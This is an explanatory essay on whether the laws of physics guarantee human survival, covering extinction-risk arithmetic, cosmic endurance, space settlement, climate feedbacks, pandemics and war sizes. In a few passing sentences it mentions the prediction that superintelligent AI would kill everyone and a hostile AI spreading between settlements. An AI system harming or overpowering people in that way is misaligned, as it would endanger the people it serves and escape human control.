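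Yudkowsky picked Conway's Game of Life partly because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so he thinks a large enough pattern could contain thinking beings. Some readers objected that this assumes a computation could be conscious, which many theists deny. The assumption makes the example more vivid, but the argument doesn't need it. The argument requires only that Life's rules, like those of known physics, produce each state from the previous one without any term for good or bad.

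### Outcomes that seem forbidden

Yudkowsky thinks that many atheists still reason as if they lived in a protected universe. They no longer trust God, but they trust democracy, technology or mutually beneficial trade in much the same way. They may admit, for example, that technology does some harm, but not that a single invention could do enough harm to outweigh all the good technology had done before. He thinks Karl Marx believed in a divine plan without believing in God. He argues that anyone who cannot picture even one universe governed by physical law in which a dreadful event happens is not yet ready to argue about its probability.

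He offers himself as the main example, and Wells would be another, but neither shows how common the habit is. The diagnosis also doesn't refute anybody's reasons. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), which examines Yudkowsky's outlook, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people who care only about evidence can still trust institutions and natural processes that have earned it. Someone may expect democracies to last because of their record, and should then be able to say what would change their mind.

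### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's essay persuades mainly by example. As a formal argument it would run as follows:

1. Physical law guarantees human survival only if every future that the laws permit from the present state contains survivors.
2. The laws permit at least one future without survivors.
3. Therefore physical law does not guarantee human survival.

Physical law guarantees human survival only if it permits no future without survivors. Yudkowsky thinks it does permit such a future because the laws have no term for value. Known physics does lack such a term, since its equations refer to quantities such as mass, charge and position and never to people. But rules can guarantee things that they do not mention. The rules of Conway's Game of Life do not mention rows of three, yet an undisturbed row of three lasts forever. Tipler claims something similar when he tries to derive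 survival from unitarity and the second law of thermodynamics, neither of which refers to life. The absence of a term for value therefore puts the burden of proof on people like Tipler, but it does not show that they are wrong.

To show that nothing in physics prevents extinction, one has to describe a physically possible future in which nobody survives. The simplest such future involves no disaster. Everyone now alive eventually dies, nobody has any more children, and nobody builds or breeds a successor. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the possibility that people will stop reproducing, but thinks it unlikely. It is hard to see how it could be physically impossible, since no law of physics requires any couple to have a child.

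Something that can happen to each person cannot always happen to everyone. Any ticket in a raffle can lose, but they can't all lose, because the rules require a winner. A guarantee of human survival would need a physical law that worked like that rule, connecting billions of separate lives so that some were always spared. Physicists know of no such law. Conservation of energy does constrain what can happen in widely separated places, but a planet can have the same energy with or without people.

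The conclusion that nothing in physics prevents human extinction is about as secure as current physics. Physicists might discover a law that protects humans or any other species, but nobody has evidence of one.

### From possible to probable

Astronomers spent three centuries on a smaller question of the same kind, whether the law of gravity guarantees that the planets will stay in their orbits (Laskar, *Is the Solar System Stable?*, 2012). Isaac Newton thought the planets' pulls on one another, and those of comets, would cause irregularities that grew "till this system wants a reformation", meaning until it needed repair. In 1773 Laplace presented calculations in which these pulls caused no lasting drift in the planets' average distances from the Sun, and for a long time mathematicians hoped to prove the whole system stable. Computer simulations have since shown that its motion is chaotic,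 so tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the planets' positions more than a few tens of millions of years ahead. Some simulations end with planets colliding within 5 billion years. In *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022), one of more than 1,900 simulated futures ended with the Earth and Mars colliding.

So gravity does not guarantee that the Earth will keep its orbit, but the danger is tiny. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) uses several thousand simulations of stars passing the Sun to examine something close to Wells's stray mass of matter. It puts the chance that the Earth collides with another planet or is thrown out of its orbit at about 0.2 per cent over the next 5 billion years, or one in 25 billion per century if spread evenly. Even this is not a probability of extinction, because people might have settled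 elsewhere by then.

The argument that extinction is possible would be just as sound if the chance were one in two. Yudkowsky writes that in a universe without a protector, "Absolutely anything, good or bad, will happen." In context, he means that whatever the laws of physics dictate will happen, however terrible, not that every possibility will come about, as the principle of plenitude holds. A reader replied that people would still want positive arguments before assigning large probabilities to the scenarios he wanted them to worry about. Yudkowsky called this fair enough, and added that no argument would convince someone who was sure that everything would be all right. Both points are sound. The essay removes a reason for putting the probability of extinction at zero, but any higher estimate has to come from studying particular dangers.

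### When the first error is final

Bostrom argues that even if the odds of catastrophe are low, people cannot rely on trial and error to manage existential risks. They learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by suffering from them many times, and each disaster left survivors who could change their habits, buildings or laws. Extinction would leave nobody to learn, and survivors of a permanent collapse would learn too late. Bostrom concludes that people must foresee new dangers and pay to prevent them before the first one strikes. He adds that institutions and moral norms that grew out of experience with smaller disasters may not be adequate for this.

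People can't learn from an existential catastrophe, but they can learn from smaller events of the same kind. Doctors learn something from epidemics that kill one person in a hundred about those that might kill half, and a false alarm at a missile base can lead to better safeguards. These lessons apply only to the extent that the largest events resemble the smaller ones, and there are no such lessons for a danger that first appears at full size.

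Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction that would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that people created, because those deciding whether to proceed could not be certain at the time. The laws of physics did rule out this way for everyone to die, but that could reassure people only once they had worked it out. They had to do so by calculation, since settling the question by experiment would have meant setting off the bomb.

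### If the future is already settled

Wells held that the events of the year 4000 are as fixed as those of 1600. If he was right and people will survive, then the exact present state rules out extinction, and the possibility argument is unsound. But this is only the trivial guarantee that determinism would provide, and nobody could work it out in advance.

Even if the laws of physics are deterministic, many futures are consistent with everything anyone could find out about the present. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) simulated the planets' orbits over 5 billion years in 1,600 versions. Mercury's starting point moved by 1.75 millimetres from each version to the next, so the first and last were less than three metres apart, a difference no astronomer could detect. Under the same laws, Mercury fell into the Sun in one version and merged with Venus in another. The Earth's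 orbit remained stable in all 1,600.

Predicting the outcome would be hard even for someone who knew every detail. Conway's Game of Life is deterministic and has only a few simple rules, but because it can carry out any computation, no general method can determine whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out.

Determinism does not make precautions pointless, though some people conclude that it does because the outcome is already settled. In Life, the pattern itself settles the outcome. A diagonal of three cells dies in two steps, but if one end cell is moved so that it touches both of the others, the three cells become a two-by-two square at the next step, which never changes again. In a deterministic world, people's precautions are part of the pattern, and a world where they take none would have a different future. Wells likewise denied that scientific knowledge of the future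 would relieve anyone of responsibility.

### One man and one war

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the Second World War. If Adolf Hitler's parents had conceived a child an hour earlier, a different sperm would have fertilised the egg, and Yudkowsky thinks the twentieth century might have gone very differently. He concludes from his reading that Hitler's personality drove events, often against the advice of his generals. He says people resist this explanation because they feel that so many deaths ought to have a larger cause.

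Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the economist John Maynard Keynes warned in 1919, before Hitler was a public figure, that the Treaty of Versailles would lead to another war. Others cited the spread of fascism across Europe and the economic crisis of 1929. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant that Germany would otherwise have been peaceful, only that history would have been substantially different and the war might not have happened. Historians are divided too. A. J. P. Taylor, for example, argued in 1961 that Hitler's foreign policy largely continued that of earlier German governments.

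Wells would have sided with the critics. The Spectator (1902), reporting on his lecture, highlighted his view that the world would be much the same if Napoleon had never been born. Wells compared humanity to a load of sand tipped from a cart. Nobody can predict where a single grain will land, but the shape of the heap is fairly predictable because the differences between grains average out.

The possibility argument doesn't depend on who is right about Hitler. If the critics are right, powerful historical forces would have produced a terrible war whoever was in charge, and that is little evidence that such forces protect people. Wells's comparison might support a natural limit on catastrophes if no individual could ever affect more than a small part of the heap, but nuclear weapons let a few people affect nearly all of it. Even Wells, who trusted in historical forces more than most, admitted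 that science could not rule out extinction.

### Protectors outside physics

Theists can reject the idea that the universe is unprotected. One reader summarised Yudkowsky's essay as the old argument that God does not exist because bad things happen, and gave the traditional answer that people cause evil by misusing their freedom. Another replied that the essay only tells people to act as though God will not save them. The essay would be a weak argument against theism, since it assumes that nobody is watching over the world. But theists can accept that the laws of physics alone do not guarantee human survival. The medieval theologians who described a world without human minds held a similar view, and relied on God's goodness to rule out such a world.

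Any God who exists has allowed plagues and genocides, so such a believer needs some reason to think that he would prevent extinction. Genesis may provide one, since God promises Noah that he will never again destroy every living creature, but he does not promise to prevent people from doing it. Carlsmith notes that theologians such as Reinhold Niebuhr insist that people have a duty to resist evil. A believer who agrees has as much reason as an atheist to work against catastrophe.

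A 2025 essay in the magazine Phi/AI applies a similar objection to artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent machines built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to the essay, this prediction makes sense if physicalism is true, meaning that everything, including consciousness, is physical. It then considers three alternatives. A Christian God might perform miracles to save people. If the world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it might step in. And if the universe has a single mind, as some cosmopsychists believe, that mind might steer all life towards balance and survival. The essay concludes that people should lower their estimates of the risk because each of these ideas has some chance of being true.

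The reasoning is valid but incomplete, and the effect may be small. Even a 20 per cent chance that there is a protector who would certainly step in would lower a 10 per cent risk only to 8 per cent. The essay also considers only the friendly versions of each idea. Bostrom lists the shutdown of a simulation among the ways humanity could end, and one of Yudkowsky's readers observed that a bored supreme being could remove everyone at once. The idea of a cosmic mind that steers all life towards survival also fits badly with the extinction of nearly every species that has ever lived.

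### Neutral laws permit safety too

If the laws of physics don't favor human survival, they don't favor extinction either. Carlsmith compares a blind process to shaking a box of sand, which will almost never make a sandcastle. Such a process has little chance of producing any particular thing that people value, but it also has little chance of producing something actively terrible, because most results are just sand. This reasoning matters less as people observe more of the world. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, for example, but anyone can check whether there is a car outside. Carlsmith adds, crediting Kaj Sotala, that vigilance uses up resources, and that the mere possibility of danger can't justify using them.

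All of this is compatible with the possibility argument, which does not claim that neutral physical laws make extinction likely. But neutral rules can still favour extinction in one respect. In Conway's Game of Life, an empty grid stays empty forever, while a living pattern may die at a later step. Human extinction is similarly permanent for practical purposes, while surviving one century does not guarantee surviving the next. This asymmetry does not make the danger large in any given century, but it means that people have to keep avoiding extinction.

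People may be able to keep avoiding extinction for a very long time. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, calls himself an optimistic cosmist because a universe that seems indifferent on the whole still lets tiny physical systems such as human beings understand it and make parts of it safe. Immune systems, courts and armies all provide protection, and they arose under the same physical laws as plagues and wars. Yudkowsky himself ends by hoping that people will build guardrails, since they can't change fundamental physics but can change how matter is organised. Nielsen warns that people aren't guaranteed to manage each new technology, and thinks thermonuclear weapons may already be a ticking bomb. Deutsch is more confident, and expects that people can overcome any danger that physics allows them to, provided they create the right knowledge in time.

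## Whether survival can be extended without limit

Deutsch set out this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In 1997 he had argued that intelligence would last until the end of the universe, but he does not claim this in the later book. He told the writer Sam Harris, in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), that civilisation and the species are guaranteed to be capable of surviving, but not guaranteed to survive.

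In the chapter *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch blames every evil, including death from disease and old age, on insufficient knowledge. His reasoning applies to any change people might want to make to the physical world, such as diverting an asteroid. If nobody could ever make the change, however much they knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and some law of nature would explain it. So either a law forbids the change or people can achieve it with the right knowledge. Deutsch calls this the momentous dichotomy.

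Harris suspected a trick of words and imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, and no law of nature forbids the operation, but everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese, so they have nothing to cut with. Deutsch replied that the laws of physics do forbid the operation there, because no knowledge could turn those materials into surgical instruments. In the same way, nobody on Earth can reach the nearest star within a year, although someone who started closer could. He denies that there are further barriers with no basis in the laws we know, such as a distance from the Sun beyond which nobody could ever travel. In an earlier essay, *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, Deutsch (2007) wrote that the laws of physics contain no "anthropocentric spite" that would halt human improvement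 at some point.

### When the knowledge comes too late

Suppose astronomers discover a large comet six months before it hits the Earth. Perhaps nothing people could build in six months would deflect it, whatever they knew. By Deutsch's own account, the laws of physics then forbid rescuing the people alive that year with the time and resources available. Alternatively, a method may exist, but nobody works it out before the impact. Deutsch would correctly say that these people died because they did not know enough in time.

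In both versions, people could have saved everyone if they had learned enough a century earlier. In this sense, no catastrophe is unavoidable in principle. Deutsch writes that no evils are insuperable in the long run, and that the only insuperable evils in the short run are parochial, meaning that they depend on accidents of time and place. But extinction could be one of these parochial evils, and it would leave nobody to benefit from the long run.

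Deutsch illustrates his optimism with the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. During that year the king might die, or the prisoner might escape or learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Deutsch points out that only one of these has to happen, even if each is unlikely. The year may also end without any of them happening.

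The dichotomy also applies to destruction. If no physical law forbids a weapon that would kill everyone, somebody with the right knowledge can build one. A defence may also be achievable, but the argument does not establish whether people will invent the weapon or the defence first. When Horgan asked Deutsch what worried him most, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he named evil ideologues with weapons of mass destruction and complained that nobody had a plan to protect people from them. Deutsch's collaborator Chiara Marletto also treats extinction as possible in *Chiara Marletto on Extinction* (2014).

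### Thinking ever more slowly

Deutsch's principle does not settle whether people could survive forever, because the laws of physics might forbid it. An ever-expanding universe keeps getting colder, and any civilisation in it has a limited supply of fuel. In 1979, Dyson tried to calculate whether that supply could support an unlimited amount of thought.

Freeman Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, not on its material. Life could then move into colder and colder forms, perhaps even a cloud of charged dust grains. He also assumed that a copy of a creature running at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. Each thought would also use half the energy, so the copy would need only a quarter of the power. In general, the speed of thought would be proportional to the temperature T, and the power required would be proportional to T².

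Suppose that T falls over time t in proportion to t^(−p). Adding up over all future time gives

total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−p) dt, and total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt

An integral of this kind stays finite only if the power of t being integrated falls faster than 1/t. If p is more than 1/2 but no more than 1, the energy is finite and the amount of thought is infinite.

Waste heat spoils this simple version. Dyson showed that a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can shed heat at a rate proportional to T³ at most. As the creature cools, this limit falls faster than the T² at which it produces heat, so below a certain temperature it would cook itself. Dyson's remedy was hibernation. The creature sleeps for a growing share of the time and goes on radiating heat while it sleeps. If the share of time it spends awake shrinks in proportion to T, each integral gains another factor of T:

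total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt, and total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt

The total amount of thought is now unlimited, and the energy it requires is finite, if p is more than 1/3 but no more than 1/2. Dyson took 3/8 as his example. Total thought then grows as the fourth root of time, so it doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times as old. He calculated that on this schedule a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever with about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

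### What accelerating expansion changes

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), after astronomers had discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a cosmological constant causes the acceleration, empty space contains faint radiation at a fixed temperature. Nothing can stay colder than that without a refrigerator, which uses energy. A living thing's temperature therefore cannot keep falling, so every thought uses at least a certain minimum of energy, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

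Krauss and Starkman also argued that the scheme would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. A civilisation made of finitely many particles also has limited memory, so it must eventually erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing them gives off heat. If it never erased anything, it could only rearrange the same data, which they do not count as life.

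These more general objections are open to dispute. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson showed that the core of his argument survives if life uses analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities, rather than digital ones. He had already suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could store memories in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which it could measure to more and more decimal places as the stars moved apart. But he accepted that his scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

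Even that may be too pessimistic if dark energy thins out as the universe grows. Freese and Kinney considered models of this kind in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. The temperature of empty space then falls too, and in many of their models it falls fast enough for hibernation to work. Krauss and Starkman had argued that a finite system must eventually run out of lower-energy states to drop into. Freese and Kinney reply that new ones keep becoming available in such a universe, though they call this speculative. They also conclude that memory would remain finite, so life might be immortal but no individual could be. The recent signs that dark energy is weakening therefore matter to Dyson's scheme as well as to Tipler's. If dark energy is constant, known physics probably forbids endless thought, and by Deutsch's principle no amount of knowledge would then make it possible.

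Krauss and Starkman put the limits at more than 10⁵⁰ years away, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so people could last for trillions of years even if thought can't continue forever. The philosopher Toby Ord told Spencer Greenberg, in *How can we save the world?* (2021), that his best guess for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years is about one in six. The fate of the universe has no bearing on that estimate, because people could die out this century even if the universe permits endless thought.

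### When risks add up to a finite sum

Whether a civilisation lasts until physics stops it depends on how its risks change over time. Let r₁ be the chance that humanity dies out in the first century from now, r₂ the chance that it dies out in the second century if it has survived the first, and so on. The chance of surviving forever is

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)...

If every risk is below 1, so that no century is certain to be the last, P is above zero only when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ... is finite.

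Because 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), multiplying all the factors together shows that P is at most e raised to the power of minus the total risk. If the total grows without limit, P is zero. If the total is finite, the risks remaining after some century add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if humanity reaches that century, it has a better than even chance of surviving all the later ones. The chance of reaching it is also above zero, since only finitely many centuries come before it, so P is above zero.

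Any constant risk of extinction, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, humanity would last 1,000 centuries on average. Ord makes the same point about a risk of 1 per cent, which would allow only about 100 more centuries, when humanity has already had some 2,000. He concludes that people must keep reducing the risk.

Suppose instead that the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every century. The risks add up to 0.2, and multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. This is far better than the constant case, although the first century is 100 times as dangerous. Nearly all the danger comes early, so people who got through the first ten centuries would have a 99.98 per cent chance of surviving all the rest.

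Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk of extinction falls fast enough. Suppose the risk in each century is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century, so that it is 10 per cent in the first, 5 per cent in the second, and so on. This risk eventually drops below any given level, but the sum of the risks grows without limit, so extinction is certain. It may take a very long time, since the chance of surviving 100 million years would still be about 24 per cent.

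Deutsch holds that problems are inevitable and soluble. If so, new dangers will keep arriving and people will have some chance of overcoming each one. Eventual extinction could still be certain, even though each risk is below 1. For a real chance of lasting, people's ability to handle dangers must also improve quickly enough to keep the sum of the risks finite. Deutsch would probably object to estimating the risks in future centuries, because they depend on knowledge that nobody has created yet. But the condition holds whether or not anyone can calculate the risks.

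### Spreading through space

Settling other worlds is one way risks might keep falling. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), worked out the mathematics for anything that can copy itself. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in any century, independently of the others, and survivors elsewhere quickly rebuild the ones that fail. With three settlements, the chance of losing all of them in any given century is one in 1,000. Because that risk stays the same every century, three settlements would not be enough to ensure survival forever.

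The number of settlements has to keep growing, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that it can grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time. For example, people might have one settlement for the first 4 centuries, two for the next 20, three for the next 100 and four for the next 500. Each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but each century in it is ten times as safe, so the stage contributes half as much risk. The contributions are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which add up to 0.8. These people would have about a 44 per cent chance of lasting forever, and after a billion years they would have only 11 settlements. If each stage lasted ten times as long as the one before, every stage would contribute the same risk and they would be certain to die out.

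The calculation depends on the settlements failing independently. If some hazard has a 0.01 per cent chance per century of destroying all of them at once, humanity will last at most a million years on average, however many worlds it occupies. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared hazards to be the main risk in practice, because even a handful of settlements are very unlikely to all fail at the same time by coincidence.

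A settlement must also be able to survive without the others. A base on Mars that relied on spare parts from Earth would fail soon after Earth stopped supplying them, and nobody is close to building one that could support itself. Martin Rees told a UK Parliament podcast that dealing with climate change is "a doddle compared to making Mars habitable". Space settlement can therefore do little to protect humanity from the dangers of the next few decades.

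### Hazards that reach every settlement

A self-sufficient colony on Mars would survive an asteroid impact or a supervolcano on Earth, but not the death of the Sun. Settlements around other stars would survive that too. An exploding star endangers only the systems near it, so a population spread across the galaxy would survive any one explosion.

Dangers that people create are harder to leave behind. Ord thinks the main risks ahead come from engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Distance helps against a disease, since a voyage between stars would take many years and an outbreak would probably appear on the way. It helps much less against a hostile artificial intelligence, which could travel anywhere people can. The design for a weapon can travel even faster, because someone can send it by radio.

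Settlements might also threaten one another. Reviewing Deutsch's book for The New York Review of Books, Dyson hoped that people who want to experiment with new kinds of body and mind would move far enough away that their failures could not harm those who stayed at home. But he warned that humanity might split into alien species with endless possibilities of strife. If every new settlement is also a possible attacker, adding more could raise the total risk.

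Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A colony elsewhere in the galaxy would therefore gain only some extra time. Much greater distances could protect people, because of the same expansion that makes Dyson's scheme fail. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in roughly 150 billion years this expansion will have carried everything outside our own supercluster of galaxies to the edge of the region that signals from here can ever reach. If decay began here after that, it could not reach people who had settled beyond the edge, though space might also decay where they were.

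The expansion also limits how far people can spread. Once the remaining galaxies are out of reach, the number of settlements can no longer grow, and any constant risk to each of them makes eventual extinction certain. Matter may not last either. Dyson assumed that protons, which are part of every atom, never decay, but physicists do not know whether that is true. If protons do decay, every settlement will eventually turn into radiation.

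## Whether nature limits the size of a catastrophe

If nature limited every catastrophe to something short of extinction, humanity could survive without distant colonies or new knowledge. There are respectable reasons to think such a limit exists. The Earth has had liquid water somewhere on its surface for three or four billion years while the Sun grew brighter, so something may be holding the climate steady. Diseases that kill quickly leave their victims little time to infect others. More than eight billion people live in almost every climate on Earth and change their habits when they have to, so a catastrophe could kill nearly all of them without causing extinction.

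All of these protections are real, but each depends on a mechanism that works under some conditions and fails under others.

### The Earth's thermostat

The Sun heats Earth about 30 per cent more strongly now than it did when the planet was young. If nothing else had changed, either the early Earth would have been frozen solid or the oceans would now be boiling. Toby Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, adds that the climate can reach either extreme quickly by geological standards. If 25 per cent more carbon left the air, oceans, soils and living things than entered them, the loss of carbon dioxide would freeze the oceans within a few million years. The opposite imbalance would boil the oceans away within a few tens of millions of years.

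Most scientists explain the Earth's long record of habitability by negative feedbacks, processes that counteract the change that triggers them. One candidate is rock weathering, in which carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and forms a weak acid that slowly breaks down silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. Warmth speeds this up, so a hot planet removes carbon dioxide from the air faster and cools down. A frozen planet removes very little, so carbon dioxide from its volcanoes builds up and gradually warms it.

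The Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s, holds that life, once established on a planet, helps to keep the planet fit for life. Lovelock and Andrew Watson illustrated the idea with an imaginary planet covered in black and white daisies. As its sun brightens, the white daisies spread at the expense of the black ones because they reflect more light and so stay cooler. Their spread cools the whole planet without any intention being involved.

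Organisms have sometimes destabilized the climate. According to Tyrrell, the first microbes to produce oxygen by photosynthesis triggered an extreme glaciation, and so did the first forests. He thinks the Gaia hypothesis lacks a clear mechanism and conflicts with recent evidence. He also doubts the weathering thermostat, because weathering does not seem to have slowed as the climate cooled over the past 66 million years.

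### A hundred thousand planets

Tyrrell ran a large simulation to find out how far a planet's feedbacks settle its fate and how far luck does. A single equation describes how each planet's average surface temperature T changes over time t:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

Here f(T) is the net warming or cooling that the planet's feedbacks cause at temperature T, and φ stands for slow pressures such as a brightening star. The computer chose both at random for each planet. To build f, it assigned random rates of warming or cooling to between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures from −10 to 60 °C, the range Tyrrell counts as habitable, and joined the points with straight lines. Some planets had stable temperatures to which they returned after a small disturbance. Others had temperature ranges in which any warming or cooling continued unchecked.

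In each run, the planet started at a random temperature and then underwent random shocks, representing events such as asteroid impacts and huge eruptions. On average there were about 12,000 shocks of around 2 degrees, 220 of around 8 degrees, and two or three of around 32 degrees. A planet succeeded if it stayed within the habitable range for three billion years, roughly the time intelligent life took to evolve on Earth.

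Tyrrell generated 100,000 planets and ran each one 100 times, keeping its feedbacks the same but varying the shocks and starting temperature. About 1.45 per cent of the ten million runs succeeded. If luck alone had decided the outcome, about 77 per cent of the planets would have succeeded at least once, whereas feedbacks alone would have made some 1,450 planets succeed every time and the rest never. The actual result was that 8,710 planets succeeded at least once, and only one succeeded on all 100 runs. According to the University of Southampton (2020), where Tyrrell works, about 8,000 of the 8,710 succeeded fewer than 50 times, and about 4,500 fewer than 10 times.

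The Earth has had only one run, and it succeeded. Simulated planets that succeeded on their first run had, on average, a 39 per cent chance of succeeding on a second, about 27 times the success rate for all planets. One success is therefore good evidence that a planet has helpful feedbacks, but poor evidence that they made success inevitable, because most of the repeat runs failed.

These percentages do not apply to the Earth. The model has no oceans, ice or living things, and Tyrrell says it is not a model of the Earth. He repeated the simulation with 37 changes to its assumptions, such as a wider habitable range or a built-in tendency towards stability. The overall success rate varied greatly, but the results always fell between those expected from pure luck and pure mechanism. That is not very surprising, since the model gives planets random feedbacks and then subjects them to random shocks.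 The small number of safe planets is more informative. When Tyrrell designed a planet whose feedbacks always pushed it strongly towards the middle of the habitable range, it survived all 1,000 runs under fairly mild shocks. A nearly perfect thermostat is therefore possible in the model, but the random procedure hardly ever produced one.

Even a perfect thermostat would only protect life in general, which doesn't guarantee that people would survive. A planet with an average temperature of 50 °C counts as habitable in the simulation. The real Earth stayed habitable through five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, each of which wiped out more than three quarters of all species. Weathering also takes hundreds of thousands of years to correct the climate, which is too slow to prevent a famine.

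### Diseases that burn out

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by R₀, the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can grow only if R₀ is above 1. In a simple model,

R₀ = β / (γ + α)

where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day, γ is the daily rate of recovery and α is the daily rate of death from the disease. Suppose each infected person infects someone every five days, so β is 0.2, and γ is 0.1. If nobody dies, the infection lasts ten days on average and R₀ is 2, so the disease spreads. If α is 0.1, half of the infected die, the average infection lasts only five days and R₀ falls to exactly 1. If α is 0.3, three quarters of them die, but they are infectious for only two and a half days. R₀ is then 0.5, and the outbreak fizzles out.

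A germ that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, but it can partly make up for this if whatever makes it deadly also makes it more infectious. Natural selection then tends to favour an intermediate level of deadliness. The best-known example is myxomatosis, a viral disease that Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains that left rabbits alive and infectious for longer had largely replaced the original. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and they are still plentiful in Australia.

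The trade-off protects the host only if killing the host stops the disease from spreading. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but usually after about ten years, which leaves plenty of time to pass it on. A germ that also lives in another species, or survives in water or soil, can persist after one host species dies out. Natural selection favours whichever strain is spreading best at the moment, even if that strain is wiping out the population it depends on.

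Two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, vanished within about a decade of black rats arriving by ship around 1899. In 2008 Kelly Wyatt and colleagues tested museum specimens for a blood parasite that black rats carry. They found it in native rats caught after the black rats arrived, but not in those caught earlier. The parasite could survive without the native rats because it could live in black rats. The evidence is not conclusive, since there were few specimens and the black rats may also have competed with the native species for food.

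The amphibian chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of frogs and salamanders, has done far more damage. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which were extinct or presumed extinct. Other researchers questioned how well the data supported these totals, but few doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species. It infects hundreds of amphibian species, some of which tolerate it, so it can persist in a stream after the last frog of a more vulnerable species has died.

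These cases show that disease can cause extinction, but not that it often does. Infectious disease contributed to only about 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. A species confined to one island or a few mountain streams is also much easier to wipe out than one that lives all over the world. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas may have killed 90 per cent of the Indigenous population, but millions of descendants of the survivors are alive today. Researchers who study these risks generally think a natural pandemic is very unlikely to kill everyone by itself.

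Engineered diseases are harder to judge from this record because it consists of germs that had to evolve by spreading from host to host. Someone who made a new germ might not be bound by the same compromises.

### Organisms outside familiar ecology

Biologists who infer limits from past epidemics assume that future organisms will resemble past ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a possible exception, mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made one. The scientists argued that immune systems and natural predators evolved alongside ordinary bacteria and might fail to control mirror ones, which could then spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had previously been working towards making such an organism.

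Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, and much of the debate since has been about how much of the preliminary research should stop. Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria could thrive outside a laboratory, and no experiment has settled the question. The warning is still a good reason not to treat ecological limits as laws. Every known disease has come from related organisms with the same basic chemistry, and a limit that has held for all of them might not apply to something outside that group.

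### The sizes of wars

Wars have no obvious mechanism like the ones that make diseases die out. In the mid-twentieth century, Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of weather forecasting, noticed that the sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely large values are rare but much less rare than experience with ordinary averages would suggest. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which the heights of Americans have a heavy tail but the same average as now. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be at least as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

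Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, fitted such a distribution to the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the share that reach a size of x or more is proportional to

x^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore makes a war only about 3.4 times as rare. Out of 1,000 wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 295 would kill at least 100,000, about 87 at least a million and about 26 at least ten million. The larger wars account for most of the deaths, because each step up the scale multiplies the deaths per war by ten but divides the number of wars by only 3.4, so total deaths nearly triple. If the curve continued forever, the average size of a war would be infinite.

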